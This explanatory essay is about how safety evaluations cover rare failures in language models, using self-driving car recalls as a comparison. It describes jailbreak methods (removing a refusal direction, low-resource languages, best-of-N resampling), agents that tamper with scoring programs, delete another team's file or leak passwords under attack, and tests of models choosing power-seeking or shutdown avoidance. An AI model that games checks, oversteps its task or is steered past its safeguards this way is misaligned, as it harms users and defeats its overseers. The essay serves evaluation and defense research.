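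The other account is about a model's internal activity, which at each token is a long list of numbers. We can picture this list as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a simple way to look for refusal in that space.

1. Average the activity over many harmful requests.
2. Average it over many harmless requests.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from "harmless" toward "harmful".

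When the researchers removed this direction from a model's activity, it stopped refusing many of 100 harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. If one direction controls refusals on every subject, a model should be able to apply what it learns from refusing one kind of request to all the others. A single direction would also help explain why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals so broadly.

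Later work complicates this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that a family of directions can produce refusals, according to a summary in *Minionese*. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, and a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that some reasoning models detected harm but lost the tendency to refuse just before answering.

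*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had a similar effect, producing more correct refusals but also more false ones. The researchers conclude that the different kinds share a core, with extra features that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

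In models that reason before answering, the written reasoning also affects whether they refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports a test on 100 harmful instructions that the models had refused. The researchers altered a model's internal activity so that its reasoning led toward compliance, then removed the alteration and gave the model the same reasoning. The reasoning had its own influence, so changing the internal activity alone did not fully control refusal.

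### One shared weakness or many gaps

Even if a model has a shared mechanism for refusing, some harmful requests may not trigger it. *Minionese* reports that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced activity in the model that barely pointed along the refusal directions, which left the mechanism "intact but untriggered".

If a model recognizes that a request is harmful but complies anyway, the fault lies in the link between recognition and refusal, and one repair might help with many subjects. If it doesn't recognize the harm, developers have to improve recognition for that kind of input or convert the input into something the model already recognizes.

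The number of safety examples needed depends heavily on which remedy works. Suppose there are 50 kinds of harm and 40 unusual forms, such as languages and ciphers. If a model has to learn every combination separately, developers need 50 × 40 = 2,000 sets of examples. If it can turn each form into plain English, developers need 50 sets, plus enough examples to make the conversion reliable, much of which the model has already learned in pretraining.

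Filtering a model's answers can similarly reduce the need for rare-case coverage. When Maskey and colleagues had a filter check only the encrypted input, GPT-4o still recovered 41% of the harmful instructions exactly, about as many as without the filter. When the same filter checked the decoded output, the figure fell to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless texts. The filter didn't have to decode anything, because GPT-4o had already done so. Such a filter could miss a harmful answer that is itself encoded.

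Strengthening a model's weakest layer may not be a permanent repair. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the layer most vulnerable to interference moved after training meant to make the model more robust. Another idea is to train a small detector to spot malicious requests from a model's internal activity. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such detectors also fail to generalize, so this approach has a coverage problem too.

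Converting inputs into plain English is also of limited use when the difficulty is in their meaning. A past-tense question is already in plain English, so developers have to decide which historical questions are acceptable, then teach the distinction with both harmful and harmless examples. The past-tense experiment needed most of its data to teach this distinction.

### Current models and agents

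Most of the models in these experiments are now old. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, has more recent data. It uses attacks from public red-teaming competitions to measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of the chemical attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed on 5.7% of the chemical attempts and 6.2% of the biological ones. Current models evidently resist many attacks, but these figures combine different kinds of jailbreak, so they can't show whether gaps in language, tense or encoding have closed.

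Agent tasks are a more important kind of unfamiliar input now that models do much of their work with tools. Anthropic attributed Claude 4's misconduct as an agent to safety data that consisted mostly of chat. To find out how common this problem is, researchers would need to give a model the same harmful requests in chat and as agent tasks, along with harmless agent tasks of equal difficulty. If the model completed the harmless tasks but refused fewer harmful requests as an agent than in chat, that would be good evidence that capability carried over better than safety.

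The largest public tests of agents don't make this comparison. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) describes a red-teaming competition on 50 agents from 10 leading laboratories. It produced 60,000 violations of the agents' rules, such as posting passwords on social media and erasing home directories. The talk's summary gives an attack success rate of 100% but also a rate of one violation in every 25 chats (4%), so the 100% must mean that attackers eventually succeeded against every target.

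We can't tell how much of this came from the change to agents, because we don't have results for the same models in ordinary chat. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks in the competition also worked on other models, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses. If their gaps were unrelated, far fewer attacks should have transferred.

Gray Swan also tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Unlike refusal tests, these use legitimate tasks and check how the agent completes them. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing boundaries to reach a goal (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

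In tests of 20 models across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. This range shows that training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But the models differ in many ways besides their safety data, and the rates don't show how many examples it took to reduce cheating or whether the improvement would carry over to tasks unlike the 25 scenarios.

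Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that a model that cheats on such tasks could behave worse when more is at stake. This is plausible because training on reward hacking has led to misconduct in other settings in several experiments. It is riskier to infer that a model is safe because it behaves well on low-stakes tasks. A model that rarely cheats when cleaning up files could still misbehave in a rare situation where there is much more to gain, or help an attacker who asks in the right way.

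## What red-teaming finds as effort grows

Developers red-team a model to find rare failures before attackers or ordinary users do. A red-teaming yield curve plots the number of failures found against effort, measured in answers, requests or hours of work. If the curve levels off early, the testers may have found most of the failures. If it keeps rising, the model has a long tail of failures, and training away the known ones leaves many others.

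How well the curve predicts later results depends on how the testers search. They can put one request to a model thousands of times, draw many different requests from a fixed source, or let people or other models change tactics as they learn what works. The first two methods repeat the same random process, so testers can use statistics to extend the curve beyond the effort already spent. Attackers who adapt change the process as they go, so their past results may predict little about what they will find next.

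### Asking the same question many times

Chat assistants usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed request shows the unwanted behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. The table shows how many requests got a harmful answer when only the model's most probable answer was used, and how many got at least one among 10,000 sampled answers to each request.

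| Model | Most probable answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the usual test, the last four models look almost equally safe. But after 10,000 answers per request, the larger Llama model had failed on four times as many requests as Olmo. The larger Llama looked safer than Qwen up to about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that.

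With so many answers, the automatic judge's mistakes matter too. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would leave 63% of the requests with at least one answer marked harmful. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's error rate was much lower than that on Olmo's answers, though it may have been higher on other models' answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Suppose 50 out of 500 answers from the copy are harmful and each has this weight. The estimated elicitation probability is then

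50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 10,000 answers to expect even one failure. In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

The more efficient estimates also made it possible to test how much wording matters. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them, and some rewrites changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of the 25 rewrites raised it from about 1 in a million to 19%, though direct sampling couldn't confirm a figure as low as 1 in a million. Still, a model that refused based only on meaning would not vary this much, so a developer who samples one wording thousands of times learns little about the next.

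The failures that resampling finds can also be used as training data, and their variety seems to matter. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a method that generates many short beginnings of answers and completes only those that look promising and differ most from one another. The method found about as many failures as large-scale random sampling, using 8 to 29% of the compute. After training on its harmful answers as examples of what to avoid, the remaining attack success rate was 24%, compared with 36% for harmful answers from ordinary random sampling and 41% for those from another search method. Random sampling tends to find the same few failures repeatedly, and near-duplicates add little coverage.

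### The same curve for jailbreaks and solved problems

Hughes, Price and colleagues described how success grows with repeated attempts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They sent each harmful request up to 10,000 times with random superficial changes, and counted the request as broken if any version worked. They broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share broken after N tries roughly followed a power law of the form

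−ln(share broken) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in tries multiplies the left side by the same factor. Suppose an attacker breaks 50% of requests with 100 tries each and 71% with 1,000. The left side has halved, from 0.69 to 0.35. The rule then predicts 84% after 10,000 tries and 92% after 100,000.

Success at solving tasks grows in much the same way. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model repeated attempts at real programming problems. A problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. They fitted a formula of the same form to results on several kinds of task.

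We would expect this agreement if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a few very hard problems or well-defended requests slow the rise in the average success rate. The constants differ between models and tasks, so one kind of success may come faster than the other. But the shape of the curve gives no reason to think that safety has a longer tail than capability.

### Forecasting the riskiest request

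If a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests and users later send 100,000, the riskiest of the 100,000 will probably be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to estimate how much riskier before the model is released.

1. Draw a set of test requests, say 1,000, at random from the same source as the requests the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, p. This can be above zero even if the model refused every time in the test.
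3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Out of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest score marks roughly the riskiest 1 in 100, and the highest marks the riskiest 1 in 1,000.
5. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend it to 1 in 100,000 or beyond.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail. If the scores follow this pattern, they rise by the same amount each time the requests become ten times rarer.

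Suppose p is 0.01% for the riskiest request in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93. Two more rises of the same size give a score of about −1.36, or a p of about 2%. The developer should then expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to get a harmful answer about 1 time in 50, even though no request in the test got one more than about 1 time in 1,000.

The researchers tried this on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using a model to write 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which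 is the more dangerous direction because it gives developers false confidence.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a telling keyword in it, because that takes little computation. A model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the keyword. They correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

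The method also works for forecasting a model's own misconduct. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their rewritten requests. They used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst results among the rest, and the forecast was fairly accurate. But the test was easy, because the remaining set was only about twice as large as the sample, and they split the rewrites at random, so many of the "unseen" requests were probably rewordings of ones in the sample.

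All of these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the source can matter. They studied runaway length and endless repetition, not compliance with harmful requests, and reached rare cases in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses, all of at least 492 tokens. They made variations of these prompts, kept the ones that still produced responses that long, and again selected the longest tenth. After three rounds of selection, about 23% of the prompts led to responses of 6,000 tokens or more. The overall probability is therefore about

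0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

or 1 in 4,300. This took 3,700 responses, and the same number drawn directly would have contained, on average, less than one that long. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 passed a higher limit of 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts.

These prompts were random strings of tokens chosen with the help of a second model. Replacing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, so the rates apply to artificial prompts rather than ordinary use. The method also requires failures that vary in degree. A response of 2,000 tokens is a step toward one of 6,000, but a flat refusal may give no sign that a slightly different request would succeed.

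### Estimating the kinds of failure not yet seen

A developer who fixes failures one kind at a time also needs to know how many kinds remain. The Good-Turing rule helps by estimating the chance that the next failure found will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of failures found so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 120 of 1,000 failures were each the only one of their kind, the next has about a 12% chance of being a new kind. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) traces the rule to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

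A find picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one. It is new to the other 999 only if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 120 of the 1,000, so the next find has about a 12% chance of being a new kind. If testers find a failure once in every 25 attempts, they will find a new kind about once in every 200.

Böhme (2018) already applied the rule to software testing in *STADS*, treating program behaviors as species and a testing campaign as an ecologist's survey. The rule estimates the chance that the next automatically generated input will reveal a new behavior, including a new vulnerability.

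In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply similar reasoning to machine learning, with data from wearable sensors and hospital admissions. They estimate that in both fields, about 95% of a system's use falls in situations that appear fewer than five times in the data. However, the hospital data covered only 275 admissions, and the estimate depends on how finely one divides the situations. If every slight difference counts as a new situation, almost everything is rare. Red-teamers would have the same difficulty deciding whether two jailbreaks are of the same kind.

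The closest application to language models is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which used about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents working on real programming projects. A language model described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a new kind of failure.

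The chance that a session would reveal a new kind of failure fell from about 15% to somewhat below 10% over 3,000 sessions. Every failure is new at the start, so the 15% is the share of sessions with a failure. A large share of failures were therefore still of new kinds after 3,000 sessions. These failures occurred in ordinary programming work, which is a capability, so a long tail of unseen failures is not unique to safety. The chance would have fallen faster if failures had been grouped into broader kinds.

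A developer who checks the estimate after every session and stops when it first looks low enough will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues give an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The bound treats all failures alike, though, and one unseen kind might do more harm than all the known ones together.

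None of these studies applies the Good-Turing rule to attackers who adapt, and doing so would require caution because the rule assumes that every find is an independent draw from a source that stays the same. Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of tasks if they know exactly how the mix changed. But they call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one test to the next, because past tests then contain no information about future ones.

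Suppose 990 of the 1,000 finds in a red-teaming competition use one popular trick, and the other ten are all different. The rule gives a 1% chance that the next find will be new. Once the developer blocks the trick, attackers will look elsewhere, and the chance could become far higher. By contrast, in a competition that pays only for new attacks, nearly every find will be the only one of its kind, so the rule will predict a steady supply of new ones even if attackers are running out of ideas.

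### Attackers who adapt

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large study of human attackers, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, mostly by crowdworkers. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The other models showed no clear trend with size.

Later attackers were more skilled and better paid. In the agent competition that Zou described, 1.8 million attempts produced the 60,000 violations, a success rate of about 3%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, reports that within 10 to 100 attempts, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested. But the total of 60,000 is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the agents have, since attackers can reuse a method that works.

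For a single expert, the yield curve may instead stay at zero for hours and then jump, because a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, works on many requests at once. The jump is hard to predict from the hours without success, so the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of two years of testing (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the institute's experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

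In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. It took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence.

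The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes suggests that developers have covered the subjects they worry about most and left others much less protected. That is a reasonable use of limited effort, but it means that the time measured for one subject is a poor guide to the time for another. The times also depend on the experts' skill. As Davies points out, attackers and defenders improve together, so 7 hours today may reflect more skill than 7 hours a year earlier.

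Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. In July 2026, the estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so the difference is probably due to the safeguards rather than the attackers.

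How much a failed attack should reassure a developer depends on the attack. Kaur compares how often an attack would break an unsafe model with how often it would break a safe one. Suppose the rates are 90% and 10%. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9, because the attack would fail 10% of the time against an unsafe model and 90% of the time against a safe one. Ordinary test prompts can be far less informative. A developer would need about 4,400 of them without a model failure to get equally strong evidence that the model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

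Skilled attackers can therefore provide much more evidence per attempt than a benchmark. But an attack provides no evidence, however high its success rate, if it breaks safe and unsafe models equally often. Kaur's rates are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to measure because nobody has a collection of models known to be safe. Kaur leaves open how adaptive search performs on very rare harms.

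### Coverage from a separate filter

Developers can also add coverage outside the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained separate classifiers to check what users send and what the model writes. They started with a list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about weapons. A language model used the list to generate a large set of examples, which they expanded with translations, rewordings and known jailbreak styles. This is also rare-case coverage, but a language model writes most of the examples, and training on them doesn't change the assistant.

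Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a first version, and none found a universal jailbreak that got most of the target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

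Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system in February 2025. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The person who found that jailbreak could use it again immediately and others could copy it, so the result does not mean that one such jailbreak turns up every 3,700 hours.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A lightweight first check screens all traffic, and a classifier that needs more compute examines only the suspicious part. This used about 40 times less compute than running the second classifier on everything. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

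The lower refusal rate matters as much as the resistance to attacks. On a million harmless requests, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 false refusals, and 0.05% means 500. *Self-Mined Hardness*, by contrast, trained a model to refuse jailbreaks, and the model's refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose by 10 percentage points or more. The systems and tests are too different for a precise comparison, but separate filters seem to make it easier to resist attacks without refusing many harmless requests. The classifier in *Rapid Response*, which developers could update after a single example of a new attack, also suggests this.

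However, the red-teaming hours mostly measure what people can do. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program that makes far more attempts than people can, and learns from each one, could find jailbreaks that thousands of hours of human effort missed.

These filters also cover only the subjects that developers list. A narrow list makes it feasible to generate examples in many languages and styles, and to keep false refusals rare. Covering every kind of harm would require a much longer list, including subjects such as self-harm or fraud, where harmful requests are harder to distinguish from harmless ones.

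## Rare cases in self-driving cars

Driving is a capability that people hold to a safety standard. Recognizing a traffic cone or predicting where a bus will go is a skill, like translation or chess, but a mistake can kill someone, so developers have to deal with failures that happen once in millions of miles. Self-driving cars give some idea of how much work a skill takes when rare failures matter. The example doesn't fully separate skill from safety, since stopping for a school bus also means obeying a rule that protects children. But these cars have driven in public for years, and US law requires their operators to report crashes, so the evidence is better than for most rare failures of language models.

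### The distance needed to prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The earlier rule for tests without a failure applies here too, with miles in place of test items. To show a rate no higher than this at 95% confidence, the cars would have to cover

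3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, about 8.8 billion miles.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Developers keep updating the software, and an update can add failures as well as remove them, so miles driven by an older version are weaker evidence about the current one.

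In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that developers may never make a car safe enough by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Whether this method works depends on how many different surprises the road contains. The invented figures below compare two worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise equally often.

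| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Any surprise occurs once in | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Kinds met in 1 billion miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Surprises left after fixing those | Almost none | 99% |

In the second world, developers fix nearly a thousand problems and the car is hardly any safer. Koopman concludes that a car also has to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation and respond safely.

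The last row of the table assumes piecemeal learning, in which each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds fell into 1,000 groups of 100, and one fix covered a whole group, the same billion miles would remove about 63% of the surprises. A heavy tail is much less of an obstacle if fixes generalize well.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs robotaxis in several US cities. On its safety page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injury or death. The published figures imply about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower. All of these figures include crashes that were not Waymo's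 fault.

Waymo's total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the company says it still hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Serious injuries take much less driving to assess because they are more common. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 19 times the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

The main criticism of the comparison is that the benchmark covers all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo agrees that no perfect comparison exists. Nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover, so researchers can't just remove them from the benchmark. But the age of the cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily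 injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Underreporting also makes the comparison less certain. Many human drivers never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmark for serious injuries. To match Waymo, careful human drivers would need a serious crash rate about one-nineteenth of the average driver's. Waymo did the analysis itself, but from crash reports that other researchers can check. The criticism gives good reason to doubt the exact percentage, but probably not to doubt that the cars have far fewer serious crashes than the average driver.

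The comparison is much weaker evidence of how the cars handle rare situations. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to include them. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

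Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This had caused no known problem with school buses until a software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved.

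Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall it filed in December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

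A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the regulator found most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on Bot Mutiny, notes that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents isn't public. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March.

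The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose the regulator counted incidents over the next ten school months, and the fix had cut the monthly number by 75%. There would be 2.5 incidents after the fix for every 2 before it, so 56% of the total would still come afterward. Waymo's fleet also grew during 2026, which would push that share higher. The fix could therefore have removed most of these failures, though it didn't remove them all.

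The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but it is limited evidence. A citation requires someone to see the violation and report it, and the first known case in September 2025 didn't lead to one.

In the original failure, the system had two objectives, staying out of the bus's way and waiting for the children, and it prioritized the wrong one. This is much closer to competing objectives in a language model than to mismatched generalization. It was also a regression, because a change in one part of the software exposed a conflict that had been harmless before. Training on many more pictures of school buses might not have helped, because the cars generally recognized that they should stop.

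### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway construction zones have been harder for Waymo to handle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

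According to the recall report, the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Only the failure to recognize the zone is clearly a gap in coverage. The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also worked on identifying planned closures in advance and gave its remote staff more ability to help. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25.

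The problem came back in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two events that concerned California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On November 5, three cars entered an active freeway closure near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway.

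California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service everywhere and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no final fix at the time and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

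A second recall issued at the same time involved a Waymo car that had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection. Something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Police directing traffic and blocked views are both familiar problems, but the combination is much rarer, and a developer who had tested each separately could easily have missed it.

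These cases support the view that the required reliability determines how much rare-case coverage a system needs. Recognizing a closed lane is largely a matter of skill, yet Waymo had to restrict freeway driving three times in one year because its cars sometimes got it wrong. However, the recall reports omit how much training data each fix used, so we can't work out how quickly the data requirement grew as failures became rarer.

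### Low averages and repeatable failures

Waymo's low crash rate and its repeated recalls are compatible, because a rare situation adds little to the average even if the car nearly always fails in it. Suppose a certain layout of cones comes up once in 5 million miles, and the car wrongly drives through it 9 times out of 10. That is only one failure per 5.6 million miles. A developer looking at the average would hardly notice, but nearly every robotaxi that reached those cones would endanger the construction workers behind them.

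Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week. Even at 2 million miles a week, the 11 closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 9 would come to about one per million miles. The overall rate was low, but the incidents came in clusters, such as the seven cars in the Bay Area on one day. Human drivers often make mistakes for different reasons, while cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Copies of a language model also tend to make the same mistakes, which is why one universal jailbreak can work for many people.

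An advantage of repeatable failures is that developers can recreate the situation, find the cause and check whether a fix works. If the same number of failures were scattered at random over ordinary driving, developers would have no particular situation to study.

The cars can also avoid collisions in situations they have misinterpreted. According to NHTSA's recall report, a car passing a stopped school bus could still detect people and avoid hitting them. Avoiding collisions is a fairly general skill, while stopping for a bus, obeying an officer and staying out of a closed lane depend more on particular rules and signals. This may be why the cars can break the same rule repeatedly without hurting anyone. But it is also partly luck, and a car moving at speed among construction workers has little room for error.

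### How developers cover rare cases

Developers can search the data a fleet collects for rare cases. Over 271 million miles, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles should turn up about 27 times. Developers can then give those cases more weight in training, which helps out of proportion to their number if noise from ordinary driving is slowing the learning. But a person or a system has to recognize that a case matters. Waymo found the cause of the school bus problem after noticing that its cars were passing buses more often than before, an increase that is easier to spot than a single odd event.

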